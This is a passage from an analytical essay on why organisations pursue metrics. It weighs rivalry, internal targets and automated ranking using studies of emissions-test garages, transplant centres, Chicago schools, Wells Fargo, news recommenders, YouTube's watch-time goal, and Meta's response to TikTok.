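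### Garages that test their own customers' cars

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, and they make most of their profit from later repairs and servicing. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so a garage could lose a customer by inspecting honestly.

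In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They measured rivalry by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After they allowed for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage and model, each extra station raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, so this amounts to a little over one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor appeared to have about three times the average effect.

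A detail of the testing rules helps to show that cheating caused the difference. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's onboard computer just before a test. This also resets several self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars built up to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made this kind of cheating much easier with older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer cars or on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than others to switch garages when there were competitors nearby.

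New stations, which had customers to win and often closed within two years, responded to each nearby competitor about four times as strongly as established stations did. The inspectors themselves had little to gain, since garages paid them by the hour and undercover investigations had found few bribes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inspectors who changed jobs took on the pass rate of their new employer. If so, an inspector's standards depended heavily on the garage, and hiring a more scrupulous inspector might have changed little.

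However, stations do not choose their locations at random, and Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates without observing it. As a check, they used a comparison group of stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, and had no customers to lose. As the competition explanation predicts, extra nearby stations did not raise pass rates in this group. But the estimates imply that each one lowered pass rates by about 0.8 percentage points, which competition can't explain. This suggests that areas with many stations differ from areas with few in ways the controls missed.

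The number of close neighbours also accounts for only a small part of the likely cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing immediately passed. These figures show that people can game a threshold on a large scale without an algorithm. They don't show what a true monopolist would do, because even a garage with no others on its street has rivals a short drive away.

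### Competing for livers

Transplant centres may have stronger reasons to resist chasing metrics. Most belong to non-profit hospitals, their doctors follow a professional code, and someone can die if an organ goes to the wrong patient. Until March 2002, American rules placed any patient in intensive care ahead of everyone outside it on the waiting list for a liver. Intensive care was supposed to indicate urgent need, but each centre decided whom to admit.

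The country was divided into 50 areas, and centres within an area had first claim on the livers donated there. Twenty-three areas had only one centre, and the others had two to six. A centre that used intensive care sparingly could lose livers to others in its area. In Chicago, where competition was intense, the authorities alleged that some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare fined the university $2 million.

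The 2002 reform based priority on blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate, and stopped giving patients an advantage for being in intensive care. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) compared the year before the reform with the year after.

| Areas | Transplant patients in intensive care, before | After | Their average severity score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
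| One centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

(A higher score means a sicker patient.)

After the reform, the share of transplant patients coming from intensive care fell by almost half where several centres competed, even though transplant patients in general were becoming sicker. Each additional centre was associated with a further fall of 3.6 percentage points. The rise in severity scores suggests that, before the reform, centres with local rivals had been putting patients in intensive care who didn't need to be there.

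Snyder found no sign that this had sent livers to the wrong people. Each centre apparently moved its sickest patients up the list, so the order stayed much the same. The centres' efforts largely cancelled out, as the platforms' efforts did in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but someone still had to pay for the unnecessary intensive care.

Snyder warns against treating the estimates as causal, because he had no random source of variation in the number of centres, and places with several centres differ from places with one in other ways. Intensive-care use also fell in areas with a single centre. This may mean that doctors there had gamed the list without a local competitor, although about a quarter of livers left their home area, so these centres still had some competition. Research on heart transplants is consistent with Snyder's main result. *Rationing through classification* cites Parker and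 colleagues (2018), who found that overtreatment of heart patients was strongly related to the number of competing transplant centres in a region.

The doctors' motives also complicate the idea of human moderation, because people's other values restrain their pursuit of a metric only if those values conflict with that pursuit. Kellogg Insight's *When people game the system it helps to shake it up* describes surgeons who manipulate the waiting list to save a patient's life. These surgeons care about much more than a place in a queue, but their concern gives them a reason to manipulate the list, since it is for the patient in front of them and not for a stranger at another hospital.

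### Strong targets without a rival

People did not need rivals to chase metrics. In 1996, Chicago's public schools began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cut-off in standardised tests. The city also put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school escaped probation by reaching a fixed mark, so it did not have to outscore other schools, and a teacher who raised scores took no revenue from anyone.

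In "Rotten Apples" (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results from 1993 to 2000 for classes whose scores jumped one year but did not hold up the next, and whose answer sheets showed signs of tampering, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true rate may have been higher, because the method could detect only clumsy or extensive cheating. After the new rules came in, cheating increased in low-achieving classrooms, where teachers had most to fear, but not in average or better ones. Because the incentives had changed while market rivalry had not, this is strong evidence for the third candidate, internal incentives.

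Wells Fargo, the American bank, is a less clear case because it had many competitors. It used the number of products per household as a proxy for how much of a customer's business it had won, and its managers promoted a goal of eight. Branch staff had sales quotas, and many met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank eventually identified as many as 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts opened from 2009 to 2016. In the five years before regulators fined it in 2016, it dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices but kept the quotas. In 2017, investigators working for its independent directors blamed the sales targets and managers' pressure on staff to meet them.

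Rivalry explains little of the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, because a fake account takes no business from another bank. The accounts brought in only a few million dollars in fees, a trivial sum for a bank of that size. Opening them made sense mainly for employees whose jobs depended on meeting a quota. Other large banks faced much the same rivals, yet a review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, did not find a systemic problem of this kind among them. Competition may still have contributed indirectly, since Wells Fargo told investors that its number of products per household was an advantage over other banks. In October 2016, when the bank dropped its quotas, it opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts than a year earlier, though the scandal must also have put customers off.

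### Cheating by hand and optimising by machine

People don't reliably moderate the pursuit of metrics. Garages passed more cars when another garage opened nearby, and teachers in Chicago altered answer sheets to keep their school off probation. These people had discretion and often a professional code, and some risked their jobs or broke the law. Removing people from decisions therefore can't fully explain why organisations pursue metrics. Rivalry probably contributes, though the Chicago schools show that it isn't a necessary cause. The best evidence for its effect comes from the garages, and the most disputed comes from credit ratings.

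Human restraint may still limit how hard people chase metrics. Jacob and Levitt found no serious cheating in the great majority of classrooms, and the measured effects of rivalry on credit grades and emissions tests are modest. Economists also tend to study gaming where they already suspect it, so the evidence probably leaves out markets where people quietly resisted pressure from competitors.

The teachers and bank staff faked results because they had few honest ways to improve them quickly. Each fake took someone's time and carried some risk of being caught, which limited how many there could be. A ranking system can raise minutes of use without faking them, usually without breaking any rule, by searching a vast supply of posts for those that keep people watching. The earlier calculation showed that a given rise in the weight on a metric can do much more harm when an organisation has more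 options to search. Automation could therefore account for much of the damage even where managers had chosen to chase the number before the software arrived.

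## Did automated ranking raise metric pursuit without a new rival?

Software may have led organisations to chase numbers harder, even though mechanics and teachers chased them without any algorithm. The best evidence comes from experiments in which software ranks content for some of a site's users and not for others. Both groups can switch to the same rival apps, so a new competitor can't explain a difference between them. Most of these experiments found that automated ranking raises engagement. YouTube's history also supports this, because its managers set an enormous target for viewing time years before TikTok competed with them.

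### What the software decides and what managers decide

An editor filling a front page guesses which stories readers will want, weighs that against what she thinks they ought to know, and puts the stories in order. In a ranking system, software predicts how readers will respond and does the sorting, but people at the company still choose how much weight each predicted response gets.

Some made-up figures show how much that choice matters. Suppose a platform has room for one of three videos, and its models predict the following for every 100 times it shows each one.

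| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Viewers who would call it time well spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip with a misleading headline | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Long compilation of stunts | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Clear lesson on fixing a tap | 10 | 50 | 9 |

With the same software and predictions, the system shows the gossip if managers put all the weight on clicks, the stunts if they put it all on minutes, and the lesson if they put it all on satisfaction.

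Automation can nevertheless remove human restraint without anyone intending it. An editor who finds a story cruel can drop it without giving a reason. Software will drop it for cruelty only if someone has thought of that criterion, found a way to measure it and added it to the formula. A company can therefore pursue engagement harder than its editors did, even if its managers care about the same things as before.

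Some publishers have tried to build such values into their ranking formulas. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) assessed a news recommender at the Dutch company FD Mediagroep against editorial values such as diversity, coverage and dynamism, then altered it to encourage more dynamic reading. Managers also control features outside the formula, such as video autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that its effect depends on the content, much as a host's automatic refills matter more for chips than for salad.

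### An editor and an algorithm on the same homepage

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared human editors directly with software. Their experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018 on a large German news site that had no paywall and earned most of its money from advertising. Editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. On randomly chosen visits, software replaced the fourth article with one from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on. The software based its choice on the reader's past clicks and what other people were reading then.

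Claussen and colleagues found that the software raised clicks on the fourth slot by about 4 per cent when they compared each reader's visits with and without it. A plain comparison of all visits showed a fall of 1.1 per cent. The two figures probably differ because many people visited only once. The software had no data on these people, who are included in the plain comparison but can't affect a comparison of the same reader's visits.

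The editors' choices drew more clicks than the software's from readers who had made up to three earlier visits. The software did better from about five visits, and by 50 it was getting 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editors. More data made little difference after that. For one week, a coding bug cut the software off from new data about individual readers, and its picks did worse than the editors'. The editors also did better on days with surprising news. Sen's explanation is that software has little data to learn from when a story breaks, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

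The software was optimised only for clicks, while the editors could also consider other things. If the editors' scruples had been losing the site many clicks, the software would probably have beaten them even with new readers. It did not, which suggests that its advantage in clicks came from using data about individual readers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that automation raised search power than that it removed human moderation.

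However, these editors may have done little to restrain the pursuit of clicks, so automation may have had little restraint to remove. They watched the site's click figures closely, and the kinds of article they favoured for the homepage also drew the most clicks. They had also chosen every article the software could pick from, so the experiment can't show what happens when software chooses from everything on the internet. Even so, readers who saw the software's picks clicked on a narrower range of news, and that range narrowed further as they made more visits.

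Editors and software differed more visibly at Apple News. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the app's Top Stories, which editors chose, with its Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose, over two months. The editors ran more news about policy and international events and used a wider range of sources, while the algorithm ran more about celebrities and entertainment. Both sections were in the same app, so different levels of competition can't explain the gap. But Apple's managers had decided that one section should show whatever was trending, and that decision may explain part of the gap.

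A publisher can also add software without removing its editors. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) tested mixing editors' choices with personalised articles at a major Norwegian news organisation in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. Readers who saw the personalised articles clicked more often and needed less navigation to find something to read. More clicks alone wouldn't show whether readers benefited, but the reduced navigation suggests they did, as one would expect when an organisation gains search power and keeps weighing other values.

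### Feeds with the ranking switched off

Social media feeds have no human editors to compare with software, so researchers compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with Meta during the 2020 American election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A random group of them had a chronological feed for three months.

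*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21 per cent less time than the ranked group (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79). A Tech Policy Press primer gives the fall as 73 per cent, but that figure compares the ranked group with average users.

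Posts from untrustworthy sources were 69 per cent more common in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked feed, but uncivil posts were 43 per cent less common. Switching off the ranking removed the company's quality rules as well as its predictions of engagement, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole formula, not just the part that pursues the metric.

Another article in Tech Policy Press argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline. People follow pages and join groups expecting software to hide most of the posts, so an unranked version of their feed is worse than a feed designed to work without ranking. If so, the 21 per cent figure overstates what ranking adds. But these results predate today's heavier reliance on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which a chronological feed of followed accounts would leave out. The same experiment might produce a larger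 fall now.

The 2020 experiment also shows how rivals could keep a company from giving up automated ranking. According to the Tech Policy Press primer, participants with the chronological feed spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok, or 2.19 hours over the study, and 20 per cent more on YouTube, or 5.63 hours. If only one company dropped ranking, it would lose some of its users' time to competitors. Even if automation caused the rise in engagement, rivalry could prevent any one company from reversing it.

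Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a newer experiment that switched ranking on as well as off. Without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these users, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations compared with staying on the chronological one. Among those who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed reduced engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

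One reason for the difference may be that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after they left it. Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why switching the ranking on changed political attitudes while switching it off did not, but it could apply to engagement too. Experiments that only switch ranking off, like the one at Meta, would then understate how much it had raised engagement. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen a chronological feed may respond to ranking differently from others. The engagement figures are also self-reported.

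Researchers have changed how a feed ranks posts without the platform's permission. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a browser extension, built by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, that reorders posts as people browse. They used it on the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign, according to The Decoder, and found that the ranking of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility affected how hostile users felt towards the other side. The extension made an automated feed take political hostility into account without changing the market in which X operated, so automation did not prevent X's managers from doing the same.

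These experiments hold the market fixed, so they are good at measuring what a formula does but can't show why managers chose it. Meta's managers had written their formula while competing with other platforms. When researchers switched the ranking off, they removed the effects of every pressure that had shaped it, including competition.

### YouTube's billion hours

Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, and Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer there, explained the managers' reasons in *Stretch* (2018), a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Doerr had taught Google the goal-setting method that the book promotes, so the chapter may give ambitious goals too much credit, but it is a detailed account by two of the people responsible.

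When Goodrow joined in February 2011, YouTube measured success mainly by views. A team at Google was building Sibyl, a recommendation system that could have raised views considerably. Goodrow doubted that views were the right target, since a misleading thumbnail gets a view even if the viewer leaves within seconds. In September he wrote to YouTube's leaders proposing that they aim for "watch time, and only watch time."

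Colleagues from Google Search resisted because they were used to sending people to the right page as quickly as possible. Goodrow asked them to imagine someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute, and another is a funny ten-minute video that may not teach it at all. They would have ranked the short one first, but he wanted the long one first because he thought people who watch for longer are happier. He took six months to win the argument, so it was a person who overcame their resistance, before the new ranking went live.

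On 15 March 2012, YouTube began ranking recommendations by watch time. Views fell by about 20 per cent in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). In a 2012 post, YouTube said that viewing time had risen immediately. Management had accepted an initial loss of revenue, because advertisements ran only before videos and people were now starting fewer of them.

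This switch does not clearly show that YouTube had begun to pursue metrics harder, because it replaced one metric with another that was arguably better for viewers. Businessworld reported that many videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. Stronger evidence came that autumn, when management set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the existing level. According to The Information, management told employees that this goal mattered more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

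After that, YouTube estimated the effect of every change on watch time, and staff had to build a consensus before making one that might reduce it. They still made some such changes. For example, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later, this had reduced watch time by half a per cent, but management kept the policy, and within three months watch time in the affected group had more than recovered. YouTube gave watch time a very high weight, but other considerations could still outweigh a small loss.

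Progress was so slow that Goodrow told his manager he would resign if the company missed the deadline. For years, his name appeared beside the goal at weekly staff meetings. In 2016, his engineers found about 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent. If each had added 0.2 per cent and the gains had compounded, the total would have been about 35 per cent. Nobody could notice such small gains by eye, so the method depended on software that could compare versions of the service across a huge audience. Goodrow confirmed in *You know what's cool?* that YouTube reached the goal that autumn. TikTok launched in the United States almost two years later.

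### Automation, ambition or older rivals?

YouTube had competitors before TikTok, but television seems to have been a source of hours to win more than a threat. Shishir Mehrotra, who announced the goal, presented a billion hours as less than 20 per cent of the world's television viewing, and Goodrow describes television in *Stretch* as something far bigger that YouTube was trying to match. Rivalry, as defined here, depends on what a company loses when a competitor does better. Neither Goodrow nor Wojcicki describes television as taking viewers from YouTube, which was already one of the largest video platforms.

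Facebook was a more direct competitor, but it appears too late in the record to explain why YouTube chose watch time. Business Insider reported that in 2015, three years after the switch, Goodrow was frustrated that journalists were comparing the two companies by views. Facebook counted a view once someone had watched a video for three seconds. Competing on that measure would have pushed YouTube back towards views, but YouTube kept watch time. Facebook may still have made managers more reluctant to relax the billion-hour goal, since The Information reported mounting competition and disappointing revenue while Wojcicki was in charge.

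Ambition is a better-supported explanation. Mehrotra and a few colleagues settled on the 2016 deadline just before he went on stage, partly because 2015 seemed too soon and 2017 sounded odd. Wojcicki could have dropped the goal when she arrived, but she kept it because she believed a clear target would energise staff. Personal responsibility for a number motivated people at YouTube much as quotas motivated staff at Wells Fargo, though YouTube's engineers had a legitimate way to raise their number.

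Supporters of the automation explanation can reply that software made this ambition possible. Once a recommender can easily raise viewing, managers have more reason to target it. The order of events fits, since Sibyl's potential to raise views led Goodrow to ask whether views were worth raising. On this account, automation can lead people to give a metric more weight, even though the choice is still theirs.

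The earlier numerical example shows that the reply depends on a further assumption. When the organisation raises its weight on the metric from 0.5 to 0.9, it loses about 1.84 units of value for each unit of the metric it gains, whether it compares 10 options or 1,000. A manager who could see both the metric and the value, and who always traded one for the other at the same rate, would choose the same weight however good the software was.

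Real managers see the metric much more clearly than the value it stands for, so when better software increases both the gain and the loss, they notice the gain but miss most of the loss. Changing a target also has drawbacks that don't depend on how well the software works. YouTube's managers spent six months arguing and accepted a sudden fall in views, which made sense only if they expected a large gain. A large expected gain can also justify paying for software in news, where Claussen and colleagues estimated that the revenue from extra clicks could easily exceed the software's cost, especially for the largest outlets.

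The reply is therefore plausible, but the YouTube case can't confirm it. Managers had wanted more viewing before they knew how to get it, and the recommender, the new metric and the billion-hour goal all arrived within about two years. Automation also didn't commit managers to watch time permanently, since they later changed what the software was supposed to achieve while it continued to choose the recommendations. In 2015, YouTube began including viewers' satisfaction in its recommendations, using surveys, likes and dislikes. By 2019, according to Fortune (2019), it was tracking total time on the site and a new measure, "quality watch time", though it had not yet settled how the new measure would work.

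## What did TikTok's arrival change at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube?

TikTok launched in the United States in 2018, when software already ranked what people saw on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Its arrival therefore lets us see how a strong new rival affects organisations that have already automated. TikTok took a great deal of users' time from Meta's apps, and Meta responded by rebuilding them around recommended video. It is much less clear whether Meta also began to care more about how long people spent on its apps, because it had set targets for this years earlier.

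Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit. In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, accused Meta of keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. After a trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg agreed with Meta. His ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes internal estimates and experiments of a kind that companies rarely publish.

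### How much time TikTok took

In 2019, before most Americans had tried TikTok, Meta blamed it for almost a quarter of the user time Instagram had lost over the previous year. In the first half of 2020, people used Meta's apps 5 per cent less than the company had expected, partly because of TikTok. According to a board document, the likely cost of TikTok's growth was $3 billion in advertising revenue.

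Meta estimated that by 2021 TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 per cent and on Instagram by 4 to 5 per cent. These averages included many people who had never downloaded TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated reduction was 17 to 26 per cent. TikTok's American audience grew from 93 million people a month in September 2020 to more than 170 million at the start of 2025, so the court thought the higher figures were probably closer to the current effect.

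Such estimates can mislead, because people who download TikTok may already have been losing interest in Facebook. A ban avoids this problem, since users don't choose when it happens. India banned TikTok in June 2020. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, estimated the ban's effect by comparing India after the ban with a weighted average of other countries, called a synthetic control. He chose the weights so that the average matched India's pattern of use before the ban.

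Nine months into India's TikTok ban, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while the control had not changed. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150 per cent, against about 25 per cent in the control, which made it about twice the level the control implied (2.5 divided by 1.25). If removing a rival increases time on Facebook by 60 per cent, the rival had reduced that time by 37.5 per cent, far more than in Meta's American estimates.

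Other events in India may account for part of the gap, because a synthetic control can't remove the effect of something that happened only there. The government banned 58 other Chinese apps on the same day, some of which also offered short videos, and Instagram introduced its copy of TikTok in India within two weeks. But Facebook had no such copy yet, and its use still rose by more than 20 per cent in the first two weeks, so the ban itself must have mattered.

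In the United States, TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, as a ban was about to take effect. Compared with the same hours on earlier weekends, people used Instagram 58 or 72 per cent more, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10 or 12 per cent more. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. An outage this short can only show where people turn first, and some may have opened other apps to find out what was going on. YouTube studied people who tried TikTok, found it down and opened another app within five minutes. Of the apps they turned to, they spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, then YouTube.

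When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Meta's own short videos were still new, so many of the people who switched had probably lost posts from friends and were accepting videos from strangers instead.

### Paying people to use Facebook less

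The court gave most weight to an experiment that List ran with 6,000 people, who installed a device that recorded how long they used each app on their phones. After four weeks of ordinary use, List randomly assigned some people to receive $4 for every hour they cut from either Facebook or Instagram, and the others to receive a fixed weekly sum. The hourly payment imitated a price rise on a free service, because people gave up $4 for each hour they spent on the app. Over the next four weeks, the people offered this payment cut their use of the app by about two thirds.

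People spent more of the freed time on YouTube than on any other app. But YouTube was already popular, so it might have received a large share of any spare time. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments began. An app that had 10 per cent of someone's phone time and then received 27 per cent of the hours they took from Facebook would have a ratio of 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the app's share of the freed time was the same as its usual share.

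| App that gained time | Ratio when people used Facebook less | Ratio when people used Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Nothing else was much above 1 except the phone's web browser, at 1.6 in the Instagram group. People evidently treat a few apps as substitutes. This is close to the scarce attention in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where competition makes platforms more addictive. However, the experiment can't show how fixed people's total screen time is.

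Facebook's closest substitute was Instagram, which Meta also owns. Meta lost little when a user moved from one to the other, so it faced weaker competition than the two apps would have faced under separate owners. TikTok increased that competition by drawing users from both.

This evidence is about how strong the rivalry was. How hard Meta tried to get users back, and what it was willing to give up to do so, has to be judged from the decisions it made rather than from where users went.

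### Reels and Shorts

Meta responded to TikTok with Reels, a stream of short videos that software picks from accounts the user doesn't follow. It launched Reels on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. To build it, Meta had to train and run a large AI model, redesign its video player and give creators video-making tools. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about $4.5 billion in 2025. Reels also carried fewer advertisements than the rest of Instagram and Facebook, and TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6 per cent of its advertising revenue in 2022.

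Meta's chief marketing officer testified that he and his colleagues discussed TikTok every week. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had to begin monthly leadership dinners with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, by reporting on TikTok's growth and his team's work on Reels.

Meta measured the effect of Reels on Instagram with a holdout experiment. Users who had Reels spent about 48 per cent more time on the app than those who did not. They also opened the app over 10 per cent more often and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he could not think of another feature with a comparable effect in his 17 years at the company. Users with Reels spent less time on the ordinary feed, so Reels partly replaced it. A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results.

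Posts from friends once filled Facebook and Instagram, but in early 2025 the share of time people spent on them was still falling. Over the previous two years, it had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook, while the share spent on Reels had more than doubled. On Instagram, it had fallen by more than a third, while the share for Reels had more than tripled.

YouTube responded with Shorts, which it began testing in India in September 2020 and brought to the United States in March 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". The change was smaller for YouTube than for Meta, because YouTube had long recommended videos from strangers and had pursued its watch-time goal before TikTok arrived. The trial evidence shows that YouTube copied a format and monitored its competitors, but it gives little reason to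 think that YouTube's managers put more weight on watch time than they had during the push for a billion hours.

Instagram and YouTube both launched copies of TikTok in India within three months of the ban there, which does not fit well with the prediction that an organisation will relax when a rival disappears. TikTok's former users were suddenly available, and neither company could leave them to the other. A ban may therefore not ease the pressure to compete if several strong competitors remain. Both companies were also working on short video for other countries, so the ban may only have led them to launch in India sooner.

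### Better search or a higher weight?

Reels gave Instagram's software an enormous new supply of videos to search, so the 48 per cent rise in time spent does not by itself show that Meta had put more weight on time. Managers who cared about minutes no more in 2020 than in 2015 would still have wanted Reels once they saw what it could do.

A sacrifice would be better evidence of a new priority, but the advertising revenue Meta gave up does not show one, because the company usually accepted less revenue at first when it launched a feature. It had done so with Facebook's mobile app and with Stories, its disappearing posts, starting with few advertisements and adding many more once people were using the product.

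Stronger evidence would be that Facebook sacrificed something users valued. In surveys, people said they wanted more posts from friends. Facebook tried showing some users 20 per cent more of these posts and others 20 per cent fewer, and time spent hardly changed in either group. A company that cared even a little about what users said they wanted might have added the posts, since time spent would hardly have changed. Meta said the reason it showed so few was that friends had stopped posting. On a given day, only about one active Facebook user in 20 shares an original post in the feed, and internal documents described adding more friends' posts as almost impossible. The court accepted this explanation. The shortage was probably real, but the experiment suggests that Facebook could have shown somewhat more of the posts it had.

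Judge Boasberg also concluded from the holdout experiment that users wanted Reels, regardless of what they said in surveys. He only needed to know where people spent their time to decide which companies Meta competed with. His conclusion is weaker as a claim about whether users are better off, because longer sessions can leave people worse off in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the feed. The 5 per cent fall in the number who quit is better evidence that users benefit, since people who foresee a net loss stay away in that model. But someone can regret an hour of videos without quitting the app.

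Meta's regular surveys showed that users' opinion of the company had fallen over the years. Executives testified that these scores mostly reflect news coverage, and the court agreed, partly because opinion varied widely between countries where the apps were identical. An internal study had found no consistent effect of users' opinion on engagement or revenue. This explains why managers could safely pay little attention to the scores, but it doesn't show how satisfied people were with the time they spent on the apps.

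### Meta's targets for time

The lawsuits over harm to children are better evidence of what managers wanted. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in the first of several test cases on whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted and harmed young users. According to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage rises in time spent.

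The Mississippi Attorney General's Office's *Meta suit summary* (2024) reports that in December 2015 Zuckerberg listed a 12 per cent rise in time spent over the following three years among the company's goals for 2016. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off its platforms* reports a target of 10 per cent for Instagram between 2016 and 2021. Meta was therefore explicitly trying to increase time spent almost three years before TikTok reached the United States.

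Facebook then appeared to change course. In January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its approximately 1.4 billion daily users. The company had knowingly accepted this drop in its metric.

Supporters of the rivalry explanation can point out that Facebook could bear the loss because it was highly profitable and TikTok had not yet launched in America. Two and a half years later, under pressure from TikTok, Meta was introducing a stream of videos from strangers. This is the closest example in Meta's record of a rival causing it to reverse a moderate policy.

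But the cut had other likely causes. Facebook was under heavy criticism after the 2016 American election, and Zuckerberg argued that the business would be stronger in the long run if people valued their time on it. Facebook was also changing its ranking to favour posts that started conversations, so it was giving up one kind of engagement partly to gain another. Reels was also more than a return to the viral videos of 2017, because the software for matching videos to individuals had improved a great deal by the time Reels appeared.

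While competing with TikTok, Meta said publicly that it had no targets for increasing the time people spent on its apps. The states' 2023 complaint, republished by HackerNoon, quotes Zuckerberg telling Congress in March 2021 that he did not give the News Feed or Instagram teams such goals. Testifying in Los Angeles, he acknowledged the earlier goals but said "we changed that", according to Good Morning America (2026). Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*, report that he said the company had consciously decided to focus on usefulness instead, and that people will use something more if it is valuable to them.

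Lanier also showed the jury later documents. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) describes "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable. Lanier responded by asking whether people may also do more of something because they are addicted to it.

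The milestones represent a 15 per cent rise in three years, slightly more than the 12 per cent goal of 2015. The difference does not show that Meta was trying harder, because the earlier figure was a goal for the company's platforms and the later one was a projection for a single app that had just gained a very popular feature. Better recommendations could have produced the extra minutes without Meta giving minutes more weight.

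Zuckerberg's account and Lanier's documents may both be accurate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of decision, and a platform can remove time spent from its team goals while still using it in company plans, launch decisions or the ranking formula. Zuckerberg's denial to Congress was about team goals. The milestones look more like company planning, and the Reels experiment shows that Meta was measuring time spent when it judged new features. Removing the goal at one level may do little if managers at another level still reward time spent.

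In a federal case that 29 states have brought against Meta, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an employee who worried that "driving sessions" gave the company a reason to make its product more addictive. Another blamed "top down directives" for pushing everything towards getting people to come back. If these messages are representative, some Meta staff objected but lacked the power to change the goals, as one would expect if human moderation fails when managers want growth.

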